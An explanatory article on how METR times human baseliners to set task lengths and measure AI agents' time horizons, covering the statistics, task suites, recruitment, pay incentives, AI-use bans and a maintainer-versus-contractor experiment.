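# Measuring how long tasks take people, as a baseline for AI agents

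## What a human time baseline is and how it is used

A human time baseline is a timed attempt by a person at a task that researchers also give to AI systems. These systems are mostly AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands, edit files and work through many steps towards a goal. Agent benchmarks consist of tasks with a checkable outcome, such as fixing a bug or training a small model, and the simplest way to report a result is the percentage of tasks an agent completes. With human times, evaluators can also describe an agent by the length of the tasks it completes, such as tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours.

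METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, is the best-known user of the method. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the full method for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They credit the idea of comparing AI capabilities with human working time to a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo.

A *baseliner* is a person evaluators pay or ask to attempt a benchmark task while being timed, and a *baseline* is one such attempt, successful or not. The *task length* is the single human time evaluators assign to a task, usually the geometric mean of the times from its successful baselines. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which its chance of success, estimated from a fitted curve, equals a chosen level, conventionally 50%. The *doubling time* is the calendar time it takes for the best models' time horizon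 to double.

### Why hours and not percentages

A score of 60% has no meaning outside the benchmark that produced it, because it depends on which tasks the designers included. Kwa and colleagues add that designers often choose questions because current models get them wrong, which biases any comparison with people. They also say that benchmarks saturate. Once the best models reach the maximum score, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers move to a harder test whose scores have no known relation to the old ones. No ordinary benchmark can usefully compare GPT-2, a text-completion model from 2019, with an agent from 2025.

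David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, said in episode *47* of the interview podcast AXRP (2026) that people had previously lacked a single quantity for plotting AI progress. They compared the simple tests of 2017 with the much harder ones of 2025 and agreed that there had been a lot of progress. Hours of skilled work provide that quantity. They exist independently of any benchmark, employers already pay for labour by the hour, and a three-second question and an eight-hour engineering project fit on the same axis. Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR in 2026, calls this "the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

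An older way to measure a task's difficulty is by how few people can do it. Rein had worked on GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions, and models now answer most of them. Models also solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet at the time of the interview they still struggled with tasks not much harder than booking a flight. Measuring task length is an attempt to capture that gap. Rein's intuition is that if the people timed already have the relevant expertise, the time they need tracks something like the number of actions in the task.

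Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that this makes tasks of different difficulty look alike. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, though far fewer people do. Rein acknowledged that his answer to this was speculative. The objection seems right in that tasks of equal length need not be equally difficult in every sense. METR's own tasks vary in how much they depend on expertise and how much on long sequences of actions. Rein said that one of them, finding a collision in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on expertise.

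### From timed attempts to a time horizon

To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires contractors with relevant skills, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then averages the times of those who succeed.

Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours. The ordinary mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours; averaging the logarithms of the three times and taking the exponential gives the same answer. If the slowest person takes 16 hours instead of 4, the ordinary mean rises to 6 hours 20 minutes, more than three times what either of the other two needed. The geometric mean rises to about 3 hours 10 minutes.

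METR uses the geometric mean because, as Rein told AXRP, some people take much longer than others and their times should not dominate the result. Completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a person is as likely to take more than twice the typical time as less than half of it. The geometric mean of such times estimates the median, the time that half of comparable people would beat, whereas very slow attempts raise the ordinary mean above it. This matters most when there are few attempts to average, as is usually the case. For tasks longer than a minute, Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful baselines across about 80 timed tasks, an average of three or four per task.

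Agents attempt the same tasks several times, about eight times each in the 2025 paper, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, evaluators use the human baseline to set the passing score as well as the task's length. On most of these tasks, an agent passes if it reaches the target score the baseliners were aiming for. On the eight-hour research tasks, it must match the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours.

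For each agent, a logistic regression then relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task, and t is the task length. The regression uses the agent's passes and fails to estimate h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians also use σ for the spread of a distribution, including the spread of completion times, but it does not have that meaning here.

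h is the 50% horizon because the logarithms cancel when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% this becomes h(1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent with that β and a 50% horizon of two hours has a predicted success rate of 80% on 24-minute tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks.

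Many tasks come in families of close variants, so Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size to keep large families from dominating the fit. They fit a separate regression for each agent, and these regressions share only the task lengths.

The formula resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Test designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people. This allows METR to express the result in hours, but it also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but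 nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain. For this part of the range, the finding supports a broader criticism by Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, that no available measure of AI is an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement.

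In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to find the trend. The doubling time is log 2 divided by the line's slope. The horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

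People misread the resulting numbers in several ways. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements. Agents can also complete some tasks longer than their horizon, as o3 did with several tasks of more than four hours, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces the horizon as the longest task an agent can do and only then gives the correct calculation. Tasks near the horizon do not all have a 50% chance of success. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Finally, METR does not add together the lengths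 of separable pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The task suites

Kwa and colleagues drew on three collections of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from 1 minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute example, the person or agent must write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from sample files. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours; one involves repairing a neural network with scrambled internal representations of words. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote these so that it could also measure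 a horizon for models from before 2023, which fail at nearly everything longer.

The paper reports over 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. SWAA accounts for 249 of them, of which 236 were successful. HCAST and RE-Bench, which have longer tasks, account for 558, of which 286 were successful, so nearly half of the attempts on these tasks did not count toward the average time. Of the 169 tasks (elsewhere the paper counts 170), 148 had human baselines, and the researchers estimated the length of the other 21.

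METR (2026) expanded the collection in January with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured human times. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. The old and new confidence intervals overlap, but shifts of this size show how much a horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as on the agent.

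Within weeks the new suite was too easy, and METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in a progress report for February. In March Cotra put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from METR's next round of evaluations, which added the longer tasks known as TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that these tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended.

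### What a task length leaves open

The measured length of a task depends on who is timed. Rein said that METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of expertise in the field, rather than random members of the public, who would never do this work in practice. Times can still vary with experience, and he guessed that a short data-processing script might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one 15 to 30. METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and a different hiring policy would have produced different times for the same tasks.

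Even an excellent engineer may have no prior knowledge of a codebase, which evaluators call having low context. A colleague who has maintained it for years has high context. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. It thinks its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job.

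Failed attempts do not count towards the task length. If a fourth baseliner in the earlier example had given up after six hours, the length would still be 2 hours. Rein accepts that a competent person's failure is evidence of a harder task. He mentioned survival analysis, a method from medical statistics for cases where observation stops before the event of interest, but thought it would need more people per task than METR had. The regression uses a single number, t, for the task length. ErnestScribbler (2026) objects in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the analysis treats t as precisely known even when it rests on a handful of attempts, or on a guess because nobody succeeded.

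## Recruiting, paying and timing the baseliners

Most of METR's measured times for tasks longer than a minute come from the HCAST task suite. Rein and colleagues, who introduced the suite in a March 2025 paper, collected 563 baselines on 189 tasks, or about three per task. The attempts took more than 1,500 hours in total, or over two and a half hours each on average. Kwa and colleagues took the human times for their 97 HCAST tasks from these baselines.

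### Finding people and matching them to tasks

The baseliners came mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, according to the HCAST paper, which Nathan Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay for the publication Transformer. By the same account, 140 people attempted about four tasks each. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities.

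METR also advertised remote, part-time work to people anywhere in the world in *Contractor Software Engineers*, a notice from around the end of 2024. Applicants needed no formal credentials. METR paid them to do a sample task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours, and judged their skill by the result. Those it hired could choose their own hours, but METR expected them to work at least 16 hours before the end of January.

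A sample task tests skill more directly than a degree does, but it also selects for people who are good at unfamiliar, self-contained tasks. An engineer with the same CV who works best in a codebase they know might not pass. The people selected this way were therefore probably somewhat faster at METR's tasks than their years of experience would suggest.

In *Bounty*, a call for people to write hard tasks for AI agents, METR asked them to imagine a decent engineer picked at random from those paid $100 to $200 an hour. This engineer would know the programming language and the usual tools, but would not have written the code in question or be an expert in the faulty component. HCAST's base pay of $50 to $100 an hour was at or below the bottom of that range, with bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour on top. Pay is only a rough guide to skill when contractors can live anywhere, but these rates don't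 suggest that METR's baseliners were exceptionally skilled.

The baseliners specialised in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and those in software engineering had the most experience. The HCAST paper acknowledges, in a passage Witkin quotes, that METR sometimes gave baseliners tasks only loosely related to their expertise, which would make them slower than a specialist or cause them to fail.

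Matching baseliners well to tasks can also distort the results. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter relative to the short ones than if the same people had done both, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

### From instructions to score

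Baseliners work in Vivaria, an open-source platform that METR uses to run AI agents, so they have the same environment as the agents. The task instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs and usually come with code, data or documentation. Every HCAST task can be completed by editing text through a command line, and few involve images.

Baseliners may use the internet, but not language models. METR let them use their usual tools, such as editor extensions and linters (programs that flag likely mistakes in code), but banned tools that would solve the task for them, such as GitHub's Copilot. It warned them that connecting their own editor to the remote machine could take about 20 minutes the first time, which would ruin the timing of a ten-minute task. But Rein and colleagues report few set-up problems in practice, and those that affected the times were mostly in the qualification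 tasks.

When the baseliner submits an answer, a program scores it between 0 and 1. Many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. On the rest, the researchers choose a target score, and the baseliner tries to reach it. Few HCAST tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because tasks that did would cost more to baseline. Submitting too early is penalized, however, so a baseliner who is unsure of an answer has reason to check it first, which adds to the recorded time.

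METR records the baseliner's screen and audio, and reviewers check the recordings by hand for cheating. If they find any, the time does not count towards the task length, even if the attempt succeeded. Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 attempts according to their appendix, but 558 according to their main text. They removed failures, attempts at HCAST tasks outside their selection, and attempts with other problems, such as the use of banned AI tools, leaving 286. They give only one total for all these exclusions, so it is unclear how many people were caught using AI.

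METR also had at least one person complete each task to check that it was possible. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so Kwa and colleagues left their times out of the baselines.

### What the clock includes

Baseliners can take a break whenever they like, and the clock stops while they are away. METR's advert told them to work swiftly the rest of the time. The recorded time is therefore active time, and a six-hour baseline may spread over several days. It can still miss some of the work, because a programmer may think of the solution on a walk while the clock is stopped. An agent gets no equivalent pause, though the effect is probably small for tasks that people finish in one sitting.

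A baseliner's recorded time also includes activities that have little to do with the difficulty of the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and noted what people were doing. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute task may contain 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work.

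Kwa and colleagues describe part of this as a fixed overhead that does not depend on how hard the task is. If the overhead is four minutes, a task with six minutes of real work is recorded as ten minutes, which is two-thirds too long, while a task with two hours of real work is recorded as only 3% too long. The overhead therefore moves short tasks closer to long ones on the scale.

This also makes human time a weak measure of difficulty for short tasks. If half of a ten-minute baseline is reading, two tasks can take the same time because one has longer instructions and the other is harder. This may help explain why the curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Nobody has tested the connection, and those tasks may be similarly hard for agents for other reasons.

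Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding, which passes network traffic from one machine to another. Kwa and colleagues had designed the tasks to need relatively little background knowledge, so they did not expect this to take so long. Witkin treats both findings as strong evidence that METR's times are inflated.

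They are strong evidence if the intended comparison is someone who does this kind of work every week and remembers the commands. They are weaker evidence if it is a freelancer starting a new job, who also has to read the brief and look up half-forgotten commands. METR recommends the freelancer comparison, under which most of the time spent relearning commands should count toward the task length. Time spent working out how to submit an answer in Vivaria should not count under either comparison. The review was small, and Kwa and colleagues present its results only as rough ranges, so they are too imprecise to correct individual task lengths.

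### Three timing designs

Timing a person until they reach a target works for most HCAST tasks. METR used different designs for its open-ended research problems and for tasks that take a few seconds.

| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseliners | Contractors | Contractors from the same pool | METR employees |
| Set in advance | Target score | Eight-hour limit | One question with a right answer |
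| Measured | Time to reach the target | Best score within the limit | Time to answer |
| Use of the result | Task length | Passing score for agents | Task length |

A RE-Bench problem has no natural end, because a model can always be a little more accurate or a program a little faster. METR therefore gave people eight hours and told them to get the highest score they could. Because METR set the time rather than measuring how long people took to finish, any mistake in the human data affects the passing score, not the task length.

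RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised their scores. If so, the passing score is harder for an agent to reach, and the agent's horizon comes out lower than it would against unaided people. The size of the effect depends on how good the tools were when the baseliners worked. If METR repeated the baselines with the AI tools of late 2026, the passing scores would presumably be far higher.

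SWAA needed a different timing method because its tasks are so short. Kwa and colleagues put the timing overhead of their usual set-up at seconds to tens of seconds. An extra ten seconds makes no practical difference to a two-hour task, but it turns a two-second task into a twelve-second one. This sixfold increase is more than two and a half doublings, and it falls at the short end of the scale, where GPT-2's horizon lies. The overhead also varies between attempts, so a one-second task could easily be recorded as longer than a ten-second one.

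METR therefore built a web app and had its own employees answer the questions in it. The timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer, so it covered only reading the question and responding. They got one try at each multiple-choice question, since otherwise they could have clicked through the options until one was right. When they had to fill in a missing word of code or the answer to a sum, they could keep trying until they got it right or decided to skip it. Four people attempted each multiple-choice question and three attempted each of the others. METR wrote 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one baseliner failed.

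SWAA times do not have to be very precise. A note on the time-horizon paper's limitations, written by one of the paper's main authors and published by METR (2026), says it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. An error of ten seconds would be well outside that range.

METR's times for tasks under about a minute come from its staff and exclude reading general instructions, while its times for longer tasks come from contractors and include all the reading. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in agents' success rates at the same point. The change in how people were timed may contribute to the jump, but the tasks also change there, from answering a single question to working in a computer environment, and the two effects can't be separated with this data.

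### Paying by the hour

METR pays baseliners by the hour, so those who take longer earn more. Witkin considers this the worst way to pay people when measuring how long they take. He adds that it differs from normal software work, where most full-time engineers are salaried.

METR offers bonuses to counteract this. It advertised a rate of $100 an hour. Baseliners who succeeded would also get $50 times the average number of hours baseliners took, and the fastest of them would get another $100 times that average.

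On a task that takes four hours on average, someone who succeeds in four hours but is not the fastest earns $400 in wages and a $200 bonus, or $150 an hour. If they take six hours, they earn more in total ($800) but less per hour ($133). Someone who succeeds in three hours and is the fastest earns $900, or $300 an hour.

Witkin argues that only one person can win the speed bonus, so the average baseliner would still do better by going slowly. This is right for someone with nothing else to do. An extra hour on the four-hour task earns $100 in wages and the speed bonus is $400, so the extra hour is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A typical baseliner competing with two others has about a one-in-three chance of winning, and an extra hour would probably lower it by less than 25 points.

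The incentive changes if the baseliner could start another task. An extra hour on the first task brings in $100, but an hour on the next one brings in $100 and progress towards another bonus. This appears to be closer to what happened. Kwa and colleagues write that their payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. That also distorts the results, but it mostly affects how many attempts fail, and it favours speed among the successful ones. The recordings also make it risky to waste time openly, though they would not reveal someone working at a comfortable pace.

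The terms had another weakness, which Witkin does not mention. On tasks with graded scores, the bonus for best performance went to the highest scorer, not the fastest, so a baseliner who had already reached the target could have a reason to keep working. If METR counted the whole attempt, the recorded time would include work that the task did not require.

None of this shows how much the pay scheme changed the times. In the comments on Transformer, a reader suggested that Witkin use his claim to predict how long a different sample with different incentives would take, so that METR or another group could test it. Witkin said he would consider it but was busy. The experiment would be simple to run on shorter tasks, for example by paying one group a fixed fee per task and another by the hour.

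Incentives were worse for some of the tasks without baselines. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025), who wrote one HCAST task under that pseudonym, describes having to recruit and manage a playtester to try the task before METR used it. Both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours, and nothing like the speed bonus favoured a shorter time. No baseliner ever succeeded at the task, so the playtester's hours became METR's main evidence for its length. abstractapplic trusts the playtester and says they were both honest, but is uneasy about an arrangement that rewarded exaggeration.

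### Criticism of the pool

Witkin's other main objection is to the sample. METR has only a few successful baselines per task, many of them from the same people, and most of those people belonged to one professional network. He argues that nobody can generalise from this to software engineers as a whole, let alone to "humans", the word METR often uses when describing its results.

He is right about the word, because METR did not sample humans or even software engineers in general. A reader who sees only the graph could easily think it had. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the measurement itself, because METR wanted people who would plausibly do such tasks in their work, as Rein told AXRP. For that purpose, the baseliners need to be competent and reasonably consistent, and a random sample of the profession would include many people who never do machine-learning research or cybersecurity.

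It is also unclear whether recruiting through a network makes the times too long or too short, because that depends on who the baseliners are compared with. The acquaintances of people who work at an AI research organisation, many with degrees from leading universities, are probably faster than the average engineer, which would make the times too short for engineers in general. Witkin concludes that METR's times are too long, and they may well be compared with specialists. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than its baseliners.

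Witkin also claims that researchers cannot calculate a proper confidence interval for the human times, because the sample is biased and the same people did several tasks. If researchers know who made each attempt, they can solve the second problem in the standard way, by estimating how fast each person tends to be and allowing for it. Bias in the sample is harder to deal with, because a confidence interval shows only how much the result would vary with other people from the same pool, not what would happen with a different pool.

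METR did not comment on Witkin's essay before it was published. METR's January 2026 note on limitations discusses some of the same issues, though its author does not name Witkin. He concedes that METR had to make judgement calls, and that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. He thinks the choices were reasonable and that consistency mattered most. He also says that building and baselining tasks was "super expensive", so the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result.

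Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, told abstractapplic in a 2025 reply that METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselining, plus infrastructure and rewards for people who wrote tasks. He wished METR had baselines for every task, but doubted it would get them before it moved on to another way of arguing that AI systems are safe. Megan Kinniment, another author, replied that the team was most confident that the trend was exponential, less confident in the exact doubling time, and least confident in the horizon of any one model.

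Consistency is a good defence if the error is the same for every task. If every measured task length were double the true one, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would not change. But METR's pool was not quite uniform. METR employees timed the shortest tasks, contractors timed the rest, and harder tasks may have gone to stronger people. Witkin suspects that using specialists would shorten the measured times for long tasks more than for short ones, which would make the real doubling time longer than METR's estimate. The note's main answer is that the task lengths cover a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error would have to grow a great deal from the shortest tasks to the longest to change the slope much.

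### Working without AI in 2026

METR had collected the HCAST baselines by early 2025. Repeating the exercise would be harder now, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. The best evidence of this comes from another METR project, which measures how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. The developers list tasks from their own projects, METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one, and the developers record how long each task takes. The tasks done without AI resemble baselines, except that the developers already know the code.

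In the first study, with data from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR began a second study in August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In an update, METR (2026) says the results have become unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part when they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

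METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder, though it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the difficulty. Those expectations are widespread. In a survey METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts the effect is that large, but a job that forbids the tools will still hold little appeal for a programmer who believes it is.

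Baselining avoids part of this problem because METR chooses the tasks, which means nobody can hold back the ones that AI would do quickly. METR lists fixed tasks among the possible remedies for its developer study, along with shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps higher pay. But baseliners have to do all of the work without AI, rather than half of it as in the developer study. The people who refuse are likely to be those who use AI most, and the remaining pool may differ from the one METR timed in 2024 in ways that a sample task would not show.

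Some of those who accept may use AI anyway. To detect this, METR relies on people to review screen and audio recordings. Reviewers should notice a coding assistant in the editor or a chatbot in a browser tab, but not a baseliner silently reading an answer from a phone. The rule has also become harder to apply because baseliners may search the web, and search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the results.

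Undetected AI use could greatly affect individual times. In the second study, the ten returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. It is much larger for certain tasks. One developer admitted to holding back tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. A baseliner who secretly used AI on such a task would make it look a tenth of its real length and would probably win the speed bonus.

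METR could let baseliners use AI, as it did for RE-Bench, but their times would then depend on the AI tools available. A task that took an unaided engineer eight hours in 2024 might take an engineer with agents one hour in 2026, and less the year after, so the same task would count as shorter each year while METR was using task length to measure AI progress. The times would also be difficult to record. Some developers in the second study said they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

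A ban does not keep the unit perfectly stable either. Programmers who have spent two years delegating to AI may have become slower without it, at least when they need the kind of detail that baseliners in the 50 recordings were already looking up. New baselines would then be longer than old ones for the same task, and agents would appear to have longer horizons without having improved. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect. METR could measure it by giving some of the original HCAST tasks to new baseliners and comparing their times with the old ones, provided it recruited people of similar skill and could be sure they were working without AI.

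## Familiarity with the codebase: maintainers and outside contractors

METR's baseliners first see a task's code when the clock starts. Most programmers work mainly on code they already know, which they can change much faster than a newcomer can. A task's measured length therefore depends on the programmer's familiarity with the code as well as their skill.

### Context and skill

Kwa and colleagues use *context* to mean knowledge that experienced employees have but that outside experts lack and the task description leaves out. METR's examples are previous conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with an existing codebase. A programmer with high context might know that one script must run before another, or that a colleague tried the obvious fix last year and had to undo it. Even a skilled programmer with low context has to discover such things.

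Skill, unlike context, is what a programmer can take from one employer to the next. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners have much less context than average employees, which lengthens the measured times, and are probably much more skilled, which shortens them. METR's note on limitations also treats the two separately, with context among the differences between benchmarks and real work, and skill among the conventions for human times.

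Issues in a working codebase can take a lot of context to resolve, unlike METR's self-contained tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment on some of METR's own issues.

### METR's own pull requests

An issue is a written request for a change to a program, such as a bug fix. A programmer responds with a pull request, a set of proposed edits that someone reviews before adding them to the codebase. Kwa and colleagues took five issues from an internal METR repository. The issues were real work that METR staff had needed to do, and the AI models had not seen the solutions in training. The researchers compared how long the issues took the repository's maintainers, the staff who look after its code, with how long they took METR's usual contractors.

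Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and maintainers score the solutions by hand, as they would review a pull request, with 1 as the top score. Different maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. Familiarity with the codebase seems to help people review changes as well as make them.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Slowdown |
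|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16× |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5× |
| 9, task 1 | 235 min | none | – | – |
| 9, task 2 | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant of the task) | 1 | 14× |
| 10 | 20 min | none | – | – |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6× |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The range comes from four pairs of times, apparently with one contractor attempt in each. Only two of the four attempts got full marks, and one of those was on the variant. The lowest ratio comes from the least successful attempt, in which the contractor on issue 8 spent 113 minutes and earned a quarter of the marks. A complete solution would presumably have taken longer. The maintainers' times also look rounded. If a fix recorded as five minutes took seven, a contractor who appeared to take 16 times as long would have taken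 less than 12 times as long.

Even with generous allowances for these problems, the contractors were several times slower than the maintainers. How the gap would change on longer tasks is much less clear. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. These differences are more alike than the ratios, which suggests that getting to know the repository took a roughly fixed amount of time, about 80 minutes.

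If unfamiliarity with the code adds a fixed 80 minutes, a contractor would need about five and a quarter hours for the 235-minute task, a third more than the maintainer. If it multiplies the time by about 12, the geometric mean of the four ratios, the contractor would need almost 50 hours. The actual time is probably between the two, because a larger change usually touches more code, so a newcomer has more to learn. A few contractor attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose time estimates assume a few hours' familiarity with the code, fit the fixed addition better. The contractors far exceeded the estimates on most of the shortest tasks, but not on those of one to four hours.

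### Where the extra time goes

Issue 11, the simplest for the maintainers, asked for simple comments in ten Python files. It took them less than five minutes. The contractor spent 93 minutes on it and received only three quarters of the marks.

Kwa and colleagues do not break down the 93 minutes, but typing the comments can account for very few of them. A maintainer already knows what each file does. A contractor has to find the right files, read them, and work out how they fit together before describing them. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of how GitHub's Copilot affects work on existing code, summarises earlier research as showing that programmers doing maintenance repeatedly find a place to focus on, inspect the related code and revise their understanding.

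The contractors were also unfamiliar with the tools and methods in the repository. Their questions, according to Kwa and colleagues, included "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a publicly available program that tracks data files and runs the steps of an analysis in order. Bootstrapping is a standard way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

Many outside experts know both, so by Kwa and colleagues' definition these were gaps in expertise rather than context, or signs that METR had not matched the contractors well to the work. Someone who had used DVC elsewhere would probably have been faster in the same unfamiliar repository. The slowdown of 5 to 18 times therefore combines the effects of context and expertise, and the experiment can't separate them. Timing the same contractors on several more issues in the repository would help, because their context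 would grow much faster than their general skill.

### Which human time predicts an agent's success

Agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the same issues. They did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

On METR's main tasks, the three models had 50% horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. With the β of 0.86 from the earlier example, the logistic formula predicts success rates for these models of 63% to 85% on a five-minute task and 12% to 32% on a 93-minute one. On issue 11, which took maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor 93, none of the 30 agent runs fully succeeded.

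That is a poor result even for a 93-minute task. But agents often succeed at a particular task every time or fail every time, so 30 failures on one issue are much weaker evidence than failures on 30 different issues. The agents did succeed at some of the work. For example, they could consistently add a missing step that creates a folder in one stage of a data pipeline.

The maintainers' times were also unlikely to predict which issues would be harder for agents, because all but one were 5 or 20 minutes, and the curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted is nearly flat in that range.

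Contractors' times may have matched the agents' results partly by coincidence, because the two groups struggled for different reasons. The agents knew the tools and techniques that puzzled the contractors, but had trouble with the larger context of the codebase. They were also bad at looking for information they lacked. In another task, Kwa and colleagues told agents that a local file described an interface. Even the agents that succeeded typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after an error.

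In a second experiment, by contrast, maintainers' times predicted an agent's success fairly well. METR (2025) used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, that had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). The model's horizon was about an hour, so the same formula predicts about 44% success on a 1.3-hour task.

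The agent may have needed less unwritten knowledge here. Both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public, and METR checked that the issues required no private information. A maintainer should have less of an advantage when a newcomer can read most of what the maintainer knows. METR also set up the software for the agent in advance.

Scoring is another possible explanation. The agent's solutions in this experiment were scored by tests, much as METR's main tasks are scored by programs, but people reviewed the pull requests from METR's own repository. When METR reviewed 15 of the agent's open-source solutions by hand, it judged that none were ready to merge into the project as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average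 of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, though its reviewers had not written the original fixes and considered the estimates very rough.

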